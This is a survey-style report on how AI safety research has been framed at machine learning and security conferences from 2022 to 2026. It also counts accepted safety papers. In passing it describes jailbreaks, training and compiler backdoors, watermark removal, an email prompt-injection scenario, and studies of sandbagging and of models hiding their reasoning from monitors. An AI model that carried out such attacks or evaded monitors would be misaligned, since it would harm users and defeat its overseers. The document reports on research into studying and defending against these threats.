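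The third workshop, NeurIPS's *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, was about systems that act. It overlapped with the red-teaming workshop. Three teams, of 16, six and four people, presented at both, each with the same author list. At the red-teaming workshop, the team of 16 reported failing to find image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models, the team of six studied hidden messages in language model outputs, and the team of four studied oversight of deceptive reasoning. If the teams presented the same work at both workshops, as the matching author lists suggest, then one paper could count as red teaming at one and as agent safety at the other.

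### Was generative AI safety new in 2024?

According to the official description of NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* workshop, none had focused on the topic in the previous two years, but at least three earlier meetings count against this claim.

In 2023 ICLR hosted *Trustworthy and Reliable Large-Scale Machine Learning Models*. Its organizers were concerned that large models discriminate, leak personal information from their training data, and give unpredictable results under attack. These concerns cover most of the seven on the 2024 home page. Later in 2023 ICML hosted a workshop on generative AI and law. Its organizers wrote a report on issues including privacy, misinformation and disinformation, according to their 2024 description for ICML. NeurIPS hosted *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* in both 2023 and 2024.

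ICML's 2024 workshops provide more examples, including *Next Generation of AI Safety* and *Foundation Models in the Wild*. The second was about large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and one of its four questions was how to deploy them safely, ethically and fairly. The 2023 examples are the fairer test, because the *Safe Generative AI* organizers may have written their proposal before the ICML workshops met in July 2024.

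A narrower version of the claim holds up. No NeurIPS workshop in 2023 had "safe" or "safety" in its title, and the earlier meetings either covered more than generative models or approached them from one side, such as law. So the word was new to NeurIPS titles on generative AI, but workshops had already covered most of the problems on the list. This is fairly clear evidence that familiar topics reappeared under a safety title, but weaker evidence about motive, because the organizers may not have known of the earlier meetings.

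### Protecting models as well as people in 2025

NeurIPS's *Lock-LLM* workshop (2025) used the vocabulary of security for a different purpose, asking for language models that outsiders cannot distil (copy by training another model on the outputs), fine-tune (train further on new data), compress or edit without permission. It also asked for watermarks and fingerprints that would let owners prove a model is theirs.

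A model that resists fine-tuning may keep its trained refusals after someone else obtains it, which protects the public, while resistance to distillation mainly protects the developer's investment. The organizers listed intellectual property theft, disinformation and the bypassing of safety training together as threats. They also invited papers on ethical questions, including fair access and dual use, meaning that the same technique can serve good and bad ends. Still, protecting the developer's property is more central to this call than to any other discussed here.

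The call for the NeurIPS workshop *Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM)* (2025) covered fairness, safety, truthfulness, privacy, explainability, robustness, cultural awareness, jailbreak defences, watermarking, consent in datasets, regulation, and the involvement of affected communities. The organizers also welcomed submissions from outside computer science. Almost any paper on the social effects of a language model would qualify, so the call gives little indication of their priorities.

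In 2025, concern about very advanced AI also appeared in workshops on responsible AI and regulation. ICML's *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025) described models as advancing towards artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, and one of its nine topics was how to align models "with potentially superhuman capabilities" to human values. RegML's *Call for Papers* (2025), for a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning that regulators can oversee, asked for ways to avoid "runaway autonomy", such as separating a system's planning from its execution and requiring human approval at certain points.

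### From models to agents

The 2022 organizers already mentioned agents in connection with harmful intermediate goals. They meant any system that pursues a goal, including future systems. In later calls, the word mostly refers to products built on language models, with access to browsers, files and other software.

This change began before 2026. In July 2024, *Future Frontiers in Trustworthy Foundation Model Agents* (2024), one half of an ICML workshop, argued that evaluating an agent requires more than checking whether its underlying model is safe, factual and robust. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the user may notice the wrong sentence and ignore it. An agent may act on the mistake by sending a message or making a purchase before anyone looks, and then base its next steps on the result.

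By 2026 there was a workshop series on agents, *Agents in the Wild*. ICLR accepted the first edition on 1 December 2025, ICML accepted the second on 1 April 2026, and NeurIPS accepted the third in July for its December meeting. The organizers gave a slightly different reason for each edition. For ICLR, they emphasized that agents make real decisions that nobody can reverse. For ICML, they added that agents interact with one another in communities that people barely supervise, citing the recent agent OpenClaw. For NeurIPS, they pointed to external tools and persistent memory, which expose agents to failures and attacks that existing safeguards do not cover.

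The organizers proposed the series' second workshop before they could learn from the first. The first workshop met in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026, the date listed for its panel on ICLR's *The Future of Safe and Secure Agents* (2026). ICML had accepted the second more than three weeks earlier, and papers for it were due by 1 May, five days after the first meeting. The organizers told ICML that the first workshop was a success, citing 235 submissions and an expected 800 attendees. Those figures are good evidence of demand, but the workshop had not yet taken place.

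The organizers billed the ICLR edition as the first dedicated venue for the safety, security and trustworthiness of agents in the wild. *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents* had met at NeurIPS 16 months earlier, and the two workshops shared an organizer. The phrase "in the wild" may narrow the claim enough to make it true, but like the claims for TSRML and *Safe Generative AI*, it exaggerates how new the subject was. Such claims deserve skepticism because proposers have to persuade the chairs that a workshop is new.

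Agents in the Wild (2026) lists twelve topics in its scope, and the organizers reused them unchanged in the call for the second edition, Agents in the Wild (2026). The focus on agents is newer than most of the concerns listed. Several are older topics with "agentic" added, such as "agentic fairness and bias", "agentic interpretability and transparency" and "agentic hallucination and factuality" (a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact). Others make sense only for systems that act, including computer-use agents, coordination among several agents, and safety over long tasks. Two more, on post-training and infrastructure, are about building agents and would also fit a workshop that wasn't about safety.

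Other organizers also turned to agents. One of the six headings for ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* was language-model agents. It covered failures in planning, ways to intervene while an agent is working, and whether an agent's long-term goals still match what its user wanted. ICLR's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025) met on the same day as the similarly named safety workshop. Its organizers followed it with a workshop on whether people can rely on agents to do delegated tasks correctly.

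ICML's *FMAI* (2026), a call about how agents fail, asked for precise definitions of failures, the conditions that trigger them, and the smallest examples that reproduce them. It also asked for evaluations that look beyond whether the agent finished its task. ACL's *The First Workshop on Interpreting Agent Behavior* (2026), which NeurIPS will host in Sydney on 11 December, notes that commercial agents now run for hours or days, and aims to study what they do in that time and how people respond. The title counts include none of these last three workshops.

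### Topics that stayed, entered and dropped out

The table compares ten workshops on eight topics. "Yes" means the organizers named the topic as a concern or invited work on it in their call, website or official description. "Partly" means they used a related term or mentioned the topic only in passing. General attacks count under robustness, and only attacks on a model's trained refusals count as jailbreaks.

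| Workshop | Existential risk | Misuse | Jailbreaks | Privacy | Bias | Robustness | Hallucination | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning Safety*, NeurIPS 2022 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | Partly |
| TSRML, NeurIPS 2022 | – | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| *Next Generation of AI Safety*, ICML 2024 | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| *Safe Generative AI*, NeurIPS 2024 | Partly | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
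| *Red Teaming GenAI*, NeurIPS 2024 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
| *Lock-LLM*, NeurIPS 2025 | – | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| *ResponsibleFM*, NeurIPS 2025 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, ICML 2025 | Partly | – | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, ICLR 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
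| *Agents in the Wild*, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2026 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Robustness is the only topic that appears in every row, at least in part. Researchers had studied it for years before anyone called the work AI safety, and it fits almost any definition of AI safety. Privacy and bias are nearly as common. Of the two NeurIPS workshops in 2022, the TSRML organizers named both topics and the CAIS organizers named neither. In 2024 the organizers of *Next Generation of AI Safety* and *Safe Generative AI* included both under a "safety" title, so the word had come to cover concerns that were labeled "trustworthy" and "socially responsible" two years earlier.

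Jailbreaks and hallucinations became workshop topics with the arrival of chatbots. The 2022 calls closed before ChatGPT came out that November, so organizers were unlikely to ask for jailbreak papers. The organizers of ICML's *Foundation Models in the Wild* named hallucination as a topic in 2024, and it is an explicit topic in both 2026 rows.

Existential risk is the topic that most clearly dropped out of the calls. Organizers made it a central subject once, in 2022, and later calls in the table contain at most a sentence about superhuman AI. Misuse is also missing from both 2026 rows, but probably because workshops have become more specialized. NeurIPS hosted a separate workshop on biosecurity safeguards in 2025, and organizers with a narrower subject have less reason to list every danger. The table covers only ten workshops, and their calls vary widely in length, so a single call could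 create or remove an apparent trend in most columns.

### Accepted papers against the calls

A call for papers is good evidence of which work the organizers would consider and which terms they expected authors to recognize, but poor evidence of what they valued, because adding a topic to a list takes little effort. TSRML's *Call for Papers* (2022) invited work on "any aspect" of the workshop's subject. Lists of accepted papers show what authors submitted and reviewers accepted.

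The title of the *Red Teaming GenAI* workshop is specific enough to check its papers against. NeurIPS lists 38 posters for the workshop, and eleven have some form of "red teaming" in the title. Judging by their titles, another 16 are about attacks, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract training data, and an attack that spreads between agents. So 27 of the 38 (71%) match the workshop's title. The other eleven include papers on gender bias, detoxifying a model's language, copying of copyrighted text, and a benchmark for unlearning (making a model forget specific data).

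Most of those eleven papers match the call, in which the organizers asked about discriminatory outputs, privacy, copyright and ways to erase unwanted content, so the papers fit the call better than the workshop's title. The six papers the organizers chose for talks were closer to the title, since five were about attacks. Only one of the 38 paper titles mentions agents, although two of the day's three related workshops were about what generative models might do once people rely on them.

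The title of *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* is very broad, and even work on making models more capable qualified. For example, an accepted paper uses knowledge of a model's internal circuits to improve its mathematical reasoning. One of the six headings in the call was about agents, but only 12 of the 144 titles (8%) contain "agent" or a related form, and one of those is about rational agents in the decision-theory sense.

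The organizers did not mention existential risk, but at least eight titles on the same list of accepted papers are about models that deceive, conceal, sabotage or otherwise act against their developers' intentions. One paper is on detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Another is on models that learn to hide their thoughts from monitors, and a third is on how much information a monitor needs to catch sabotage. Researchers concerned with losing control of advanced AI study these problems, and in 2022 such papers would have fitted the monitoring area of the CAIS workshop. At least some of that research continued after organizers stopped using the phrase "existential risk".

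The calls and the selected papers differ most on fairness. The *ResponsibleFM* organizers listed fairness first among their topics and invited a keynote on it, but none of the nine papers on their oral programme has fairness or bias in its title. The subjects of those papers include hallucination, automated red teaming, and hidden charges in language-model services. The organizers of *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* did not mention fairness or bias in their call, but three of the 20 papers they chose for spotlight talks were about fairness.

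## AI safety at security conferences

Computer security researchers studied attacks on machine learning years before NeurIPS hosted its first safety workshop. They publish mainly at four conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the USENIX Security Symposium, and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Workshops attached to these conferences cover jailbreaks, leaks of training data and hijacked agents, although the organizers have been slower to call them safety problems.

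### How security venues differ

Unlike NeurIPS workshops, most workshops at security conferences are archival. ACM publishes every paper accepted at AISec, the AI and security workshop held with CCS, in its Digital Library. AISec submissions may not overlap substantially with a paper already published or under review elsewhere. S&P takes only unpublished work, according to IEEE's call for 2026. A security researcher therefore has to choose between presenting a study at the workshop and at the main conference, while a machine learning researcher can usually present the same study at both.

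Archival workshops are more like small conferences than non-archival ones are. AISec received 72 submissions in 2024 and accepted 18, or 25%, according to the proceedings, *AISec '24* (2024). The NeurIPS main track was about as selective in 2025. AISec's 2026 decisions came 47 days after the deadline, compared with 26 days at ICLR's workshop on trustworthy AI. A count of archival papers is less likely to include the same study twice.

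Some workshops let researchers present work without formally publishing it there. In 2014 ACM's AISec experimented with inviting presentation-only papers on research that was under review elsewhere or already published that year. IEEE's 8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop, held at S&P in 2025, had an archival track for papers of up to six pages and a non-archival track for abstracts of up to three. Its programme lists ten full papers and six abstracts. DeMeSSAI, a workshop in its fourth edition, has no formal proceedings and welcomes papers that have been published elsewhere.

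Security papers also tend to start from an attacker model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two papers from AISec 2024 show how much these assumptions can vary. Maor Biton Dor and Yisroel Mirsky studied an attacker who copies a model by querying it, without any of its training data. Giovanni Apruzzese, Aurore Fass and Fabio Pierazzi considered one who has no access to a network's intrusion detector and has to alter traffic blindly. A defence that works against the second attacker may do nothing against the first. In a keynote listed on ACM's programme for that year, Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft argued that developers should decide which attacks they consider a threat before choosing a defence, because defences designed against "any" attack are hard to tune.

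This way of working best suits AI safety problems with an obvious attacker, such as jailbreaks. It fits less well when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because there is no attacker unless the researchers treat the model itself as the adversary.

Security conferences also have established rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. S&P 2026, for example, required authors to report any vulnerability they found to the makers of the affected system by the rebuttal deadline, unless the chairs agreed to a later date.

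### AISec and the deep learning workshop before 2022

AISec began in 2008. By its seventh edition, in 2014, the organizers were seeking papers both on using AI to protect computers and on protecting AI and the data behind it. The first group of topics included detecting spam, phishing, malware and botnets (networks of hijacked machines). The second included adversarial learning and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from a dataset. The organizers noted that AI was already part of electrical grids, road networks and healthcare. Engineers in those industries would describe many failures there as safety failures, but the word "safety" does not appear in the call for papers.

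IEEE's *4th Deep Learning and Security Workshop*, held at S&P in May 2021, covered the same two directions for neural networks. Two of its six papers were about malware detection, and the others were about robocalls, unfamiliar inputs, protecting the models inside Android apps, and federated learning. In one keynote, Sadia Afroz explained that academic attacks designed only against machine learning models fail to evade real antivirus products. The last session was a panel on what machine learning needs, beyond security, to become trustworthy, though the workshop's call did not use the word "safety".

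The workshop *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, held at ICLR in the same month, invited papers on many of the same attacks but also listed "AI safety for real-world deployment" and "futuristic concerns about AI safety" as topics. This comparison covers only two workshops, but it suggests that the word "safety" came into use on the machine learning side first.

AISec is the only one of these workshops with a long public record of submissions:

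| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 2014 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| 2018 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| 2024 | 72 | 18 | 25% |
| 2025 | – | 24 | – |
| 2026 | – | 39 | – |

Submissions to the AISec workshop grew by 12 in the first ten years and by 40 in the next six. Accepted papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. The workshop's home pages for 2025 and 2026 do not give the number of submissions, so the recent growth could come from more submissions, less selective reviewing, or both. The growth also does not show a turn to AI safety, since AISec also covers work such as using language models to catch phishing emails.

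### SaTML, a conference of its own

On 20 May 2022, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto announced a new conference, the 2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, known as SaTML (Papernot, 2022). Papernot chaired its programme committee with Patrick McDaniel, his former doctoral adviser. They wanted the conference to improve understanding of vulnerabilities inherent in machine learning systems, explore robustness, and help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" around trustworthy machine learning.

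Until then, this community had met at conferences run by others. *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* (Wyllie, 2024) quotes Papernot as saying that the people they had brought together at workshops and at machine learning and security conferences now had a home. The founders also remained active in mainstream security research, and IEEE lists Papernot as a programme chair of S&P 2026.

The first edition took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8 to 10 February 2023. IEEE invited research papers, position papers, and "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organize and assess existing work. The eleven areas of interest included attacks, defences, privacy, and forensic analysis (working out afterwards why a model produced a particular output), as well as fairness, accountability and transparency, the traditional subjects of AI ethics research. The scope was wider than AISec's at the time.

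SaTML 2023 did emphasize fairness. Its contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp, *SaTML 2023* (2023), starts with a paper on verifying the fairness of tree-based classifiers. The next paper, judging by its title, covers a privacy attack that uses information about fairness to reconstruct people's sensitive attributes. Staff of the AI company Arthur, who presented a paper at the conference, described it in *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023) as focusing on responsible AI topics such as fairness and explainability "while also welcoming" adversarial machine learning, whereas Papernot's announcement had put vulnerabilities first. People in responsible AI and people in adversarial machine learning could evidently each see the conference as mainly about their own field.

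The second edition, in Toronto in April 2024, had 34 papers in nine sessions, plus keynotes, tutorials and a competition track. Papernot chaired it with Carmela Troncoso of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne. Inioluwa Deborah Raji gave a keynote on auditing AI systems and argued that the aim of an audit is to hold someone accountable, not just to evaluate a model. Somesh Jha's keynote was about watermarks that identify text or images as AI-generated. Jha described several ways to remove them and suggested that AI companies worry more about forgery, in which someone writes a defamatory article and adds a company's watermark to it.

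Much of the last day was about backdoors. To plant one, an attacker might add a small logo to some training images and change their labels. The trained model works normally until it is shown an image with the logo, when it gives the label the attacker chose. Eleanor Clifford and colleagues presented a paper on ImpNet, an attack in which the backdoor is inserted by the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into machine instructions. Checking the training data would not reveal this backdoor, because it is added later. Clifford advised the audience not to accept a proprietary compiler unless they, or someone they trust, can audit it.

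IEEE held the third SaTML in Copenhagen in April 2025 and the fourth in Munich from 23 to 25 March 2026. Konrad Rieck and Rachel Cummings were programme chairs for the fourth, according to *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), a page from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD. Papers were due on 24 September 2025, the same day as ICLR's, so the two conferences competed for submissions. IEEE's conference page listed a full conference review schedule, with early rejections in October, two weeks of discussion and revision from 19 November, and decisions on 10 December.

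IEEE's 2026 call describes the subject as the security, privacy and fairness of learning algorithms and systems. Accountability and transparency are no longer on the list of topics, but the list is open, so organizers would probably still consider papers on them. "Safe" appears once in each list, next to "secure", in the phrases "securely and safely integrating ML into systems" (2023) and "secure and safe machine learning in practice" (2026).

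The competitions are closer to conventional security. One 2026 competition, announced in ACL's *Call for Participation*, asked teams to remove backdoors from language models that others had trained. The defences had to be lightweight and preserve the model's ordinary performance, as a company would need if it downloaded a model from a public site.

SaTML's acceptance rate is hard to establish. Wyllie reports 34 accepted papers for 2024 but not the number of submissions, and the calls for papers for the other years came out before there were any results. SaTML accepted almost twice as many papers as AISec in 2024, but one year's total is not enough to tell whether SaTML is growing.

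### Workshops on generative AI and agents

The SAGAI workshop began at S&P in May 2024, with organizers from Google, Stanford and the University of Wisconsin. On its IEEE page, they cited earlier research on robustness to argue that developers probably cannot always train generative models to be intrinsically safe and secure. Products also combine several models with databases and other software. So the organizers wanted researchers to assume that the model may fail and to protect the whole system.

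Unusually, SAGAI's call excluded techniques for pre-training or fine-tuning a model, including training for alignment, because other venues already covered them. Authors could still submit work on alignment in systems that combine models with other components. The organizers welcomed "all aspects of safety, security, and privacy", but they meant the safety of the finished system, so much of what machine learning workshops call safety research was out of scope.

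In 2024, the full name of the CCS workshop LAMPS was *Large AI Systems and Models with Privacy and Safety Analysis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LAMPS '24*). In the 2025 proceedings, "Security" replaces "Safety" (Lam, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *LAMPS 2025 Chairs Welcome*). At least six of the eight people who signed the 2024 summary also signed the 2025 welcome, so a new team does not explain the change. In both years, the organizers described their concern as the privacy and cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

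The new title fits that description better, but the old word still appeared in the programme. In a keynote listed by LAMPS for 2025, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM discussed "safety risks" in fine-tuning, jailbreaks and red teaming. These organizers and speakers seem to have used the two words almost interchangeably.

Other organizers preferred the terms "security" and "trust". NDSS Symposium's *Co-located Events 2026* includes LAST-X (LLM Assisted Security and Trust Exploration). One paper listed in NDSS Symposium's *Workshop on LLM Assisted Security and Trust Exploration (LAST-X) 2026 Accepted Papers* is about why language models rank software vulnerabilities better when those vulnerabilities are newer than the models' training data. This work applies AI to security and has little connection to AI safety. The second 3D-Sec workshop, which ACM co-located with CCS in 2026, covered deepfakes and disinformation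 as security risks. Organizers of machine learning workshops often classify the same problems as misuse.

A few venues have both "safety" and "security" in their titles, but they are small. The first *International Workshop on AI Safety and Security*, in 2026, received 18 submissions, 11 of them from researchers in the UK, according to Shujun Li's *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)'s Report*. The organizers accepted seven, or 44% of the 16 papers that remained after authors withdrew two before review.

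S&P has room for far fewer workshops than the machine learning conferences do. IEEE listed seven there in 2025 and planned to host at most seven in 2026, so a new subject can be added only if another is dropped. Counting words in titles is not much help in finding AI safety workshops here, because five of the seven titles from 2025 contain a form of "secure" or "security", and the only one with "safe" belongs to a long-running workshop on the *Internet of Safe Things*, meaning connected devices.

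IEEE's page for 2027 still seems to list the 2026 workshops, since it includes the twelfth LangSec workshop, which LangSec dates to 21 May 2026. SAGAI is still on the list, but the deep learning workshop is not. The list also has a new affiliated workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development. No workshop title on it contains "safe" or "safety".

### AI in the main programme

Workshops can take up new topics more easily than a long-running conference such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), which has met since 1980. The call for S&P 2026 lists 33 topics, none of which mentions safety. Four are about machine learning: confidentiality and privacy of data, integrity and availability of systems, novel attacks, and verifying security and privacy properties. The first two follow the traditional division of computer security into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

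The chairs may reject papers "without a clear application to security or privacy" before a full review. A study of jailbreaks easily meets this requirement. A study of whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend would need a security argument, perhaps that such a model is an insider threat. The same call includes hate, harassment and online abuse, and security for at-risk populations, so the restriction does not reflect a lack of interest in harm to people.

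S&P's 2026 topic list cannot establish how the conference's topics have changed since 2022, and USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS write their own lists. The S&P list clearly shows, however, that researchers could submit AI work to a leading security conference in 2026 with little reference to "safety".

### Prompt injection as a test case

Researchers can reasonably describe prompt injection as a failure of either alignment or security. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize their email, which includes a stranger's message with hidden instructions to forward private files. If the agent obeys, it has failed to do what its user intended, which is close to the usual definition of misalignment. It has also treated untrusted data as a command, which is a familiar kind of security failure.

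The LangSec organizers argue that any software that processes inputs is in effect an interpreter, and its inputs are programs. Validating the inputs then requires a precise description of the valid ones. A file format can be described this way, but ordinary language has no precise description that separates harmless requests from harmful ones, which helps explain why prompt injection is so hard to filter out.

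| Call for papers | Where prompt injection fits | "Safe" or "safety" among the topics |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAI 2024 | A topic of its own, about protections | Only alongside security and privacy |
| Deep learning workshop 2025 | Named with jailbreaks, as an attack | None |
| AISec 2025 | Not named; "securing AI agents" is closest | One line, shared with ethics |
| S&P 2026, main programme | Not named; a novel attack on machine learning | None |
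| SECAI 2026 | An example under agent "security, safety, and governance" | In that heading |
| AISec 2026 | Not named; security of AI systems, or guardrails for agents | A heading with ten topics |

SecAI (listed in the table as SECAI) is a workshop at ESORICS, a European security conference. Its organizers are the only ones here who explicitly put prompt injection under a heading that includes the word "safety", though the word comes second in that heading. The others mostly treat prompt injection as an attack.

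The titles of accepted papers at AISec give the same impression. One of the 18 titles in 2024 mentions prompt injection, as do three of the 24 on ACM's list for 2025. "Safety" appears in no titles in 2024 and in one in 2025, for a paper on how fine-tuning a model for cybersecurity affects its safety. "Alignment" appears in one title each year. In 2025 it refers to training a model to behave as intended, and the paper is about poisoning that training to make prompt injection more effective. In 2024 the word has an unrelated technical meaning.

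The proposed defences also come from security. In a keynote at AISec 2026, Boris Köpf of Microsoft divided most current defences for agents into those that work only with some probability and those that require a person to approve each important action, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Köpf recommended information-flow control, in which the system labels each piece of data by how secret and trustworthy it is, tracks the labels as the agent works, and applies fixed rules about what the data may influence. In the email example, a rule could stop a stranger's text from determining where files go, however the model interprets the message.

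Security researchers also expect attackers to adapt to a defence. At a Stanford meeting in June 2026, Milad Nasr of Anthropic presented stronger adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. These attacks get past protections against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Many security researchers see prompt injection as a technique that can be harmful or protective depending on who it is used against, and Dario Pasquini's work shows why. At AISec 2024, Pasquini and two colleagues presented a family of prompt injection attacks that do not rely on handwritten phrases. Two years later, Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese won one of the workshop's two distinguished paper awards for a paper on using prompt injection as a defence, with instructions aimed at an AI system carrying out a cyberattack.

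When speakers at these venues do say "safety", they often mean a property that developers build into a model and that security researchers test by attacking it. Alexandra Dmitrienko's keynote at AISec 2026 was about how an attacker can manipulate parts of a model to undermine its "safety alignment", the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. SAGAI's organizers similarly invited attacks against "safety, security, and privacy mechanisms".

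AISec's 2026 call expanded the single line on the safety and ethics of generative AI from 2024 and 2025 into a heading, "AI Safety and Trustworthiness", with ten of the call's 35 topics. They include deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' goals), sandbagging, scalable oversight, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. These topics come from alignment research and were not on AISec's earlier lists under other names, so most of this change is an expansion of scope. Adversarial machine learning and the security of AI systems remained under a heading on theory.

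The programme changed less than the call for papers. In The Hague on 15 November 2026, the chairs divided the day into AI for security and the security of AI, much as in 2014, with no session on safety. They honoured four papers as winners or runners-up. *ScopeBench* was the closest of these to the call's new heading, but the chairs listed it under AI for security. It examines whether agents stay within agreed boundaries when their goal gives them a reason to cross them.

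## Safety research among accepted conference papers

NeurIPS accepted one workshop with a safety word in its title in 2022 and one in 2025, but safety papers became much more common in main conference programmes over those years. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, and by 2025 safety papers outnumbered those on AI ethics. Other researchers define safety differently, and some report much smaller growth.

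### Sorting 69,290 papers

Of the papers from the ten conferences, 76.5% come from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, 21.1% from three conferences on language technology (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and 2.5% from three smaller conferences on AI's effects on society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva and Oduro counted only main-track papers, leaving out workshops, datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, and the "Findings" volumes in which language conferences publish additional papers.

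A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI ethics is research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody answers for.
- AI safety is research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.
- Reliability and explainability covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models.
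- General machine learning is everything else.

In this first stage, the model had to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because a paper dropped here could not be recovered later. It kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers. In the second stage, a related model with a longer prompt rated the concern in each paper as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. Excluding the papers where it was a side note removed almost a third of the safety papers, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

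| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The growth of the conferences, which almost tripled in size, explains little of the increase in safety papers. At the 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025. The sharpest change came between 2023 and 2024, which Silva and Oduro connect with the institutional rise of AI safety in 2023. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would also fit the timing, since many 2024 papers report research done the year before.

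Safety research overtook ethics research even though ethics also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213. In 2025, safety led by only 69 papers across all ten conferences, but by 419 at the seven machine learning and language conferences, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

### What the safety papers study

Interpretability (761 papers), red teaming (422) and alignment training (398) account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are about the dangers that feature most in public arguments for AI safety. Of these, 14 are on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (preventing a model that may be untrustworthy from doing damage) and one on biological risk.

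The figure of 28 probably understates this research. Each paper has one primary subfield, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception may count only as interpretability. Tests of dangerous capabilities also fit well in the benchmark tracks that the study excludes. And some work appears at workshops, such as the 2026 ICLR workshop on trustworthy AI.

The mix of subfields changed as the total grew. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason, fell from 18% to 0.6% because other subfields grew. Those percentages correspond to six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025, although Silva and Oduro describe the subfield as having almost disappeared.

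Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213, only if interpretability is counted as safety research. Without it, the safety total falls to about 865, and the two fields are roughly level at the machine learning and language conferences. Safety research still grew by this narrower count, from only 15 papers in 2020.

Safety researchers mostly study models rather than the people who use them. Automated metrics appear in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers include a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.4% include an audit, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers.

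### How reliable the labels are

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having Gemma 4, a model from a different company, repeat both stages on samples of 400 and 454 papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note.

Even 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers pass this test and two careless judges would often agree by luck. Two models that each passed a random 80% of papers would agree on 68% of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

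κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for the side-note test was 0.46, which implies chance agreement of about 0.72. The models' agreement was therefore 0.13 above chance, out of a possible 0.28. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates. Gwet's AC1, an alternative designed for such cases, gives 0.79.

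One of the two authors then labelled every case in which the models disagreed on a label important to the findings, 131 labels on 124 papers. The author's label matched the study's in 96 cases (73%), including 29 of the 34 disagreements about side notes. At the first stage, the two matched in only 12 of 30 cases, but all 18 errors were papers kept by mistake, which the second stage could still remove. The check is limited because only one person, a co-author of the study, did the labelling, and nobody reviewed papers on which both models may have made the same mistake.

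The weak step casts more doubt on how much the share grew than on whether it grew. According to Silva and Oduro, the first-stage share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year. It was therefore 2% to 2.5% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, a three- to fourfold increase, while the final share increased thirteenfold. Both shares rose by about six percentage points, which is the safer figure to quote.

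### How the definition changes the count

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) covers nearly the same years but defines safety more broadly. Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers at twelve venues, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove papers whose main contribution was not in safety or ethics. The safety keywords include "explainability", "distributional shift" and even "validation", while "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are on the ethics list. They then labelled the remaining papers by the proportion of safety and ethics keywords each matched, which gave 2,874 purely safety papers, 2,959 purely ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

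Their validation figure, a kappa of 0.925 between two human annotators, is much higher than the 0.46 above, but it is probably plain agreement with no correction for chance. The annotators agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925.

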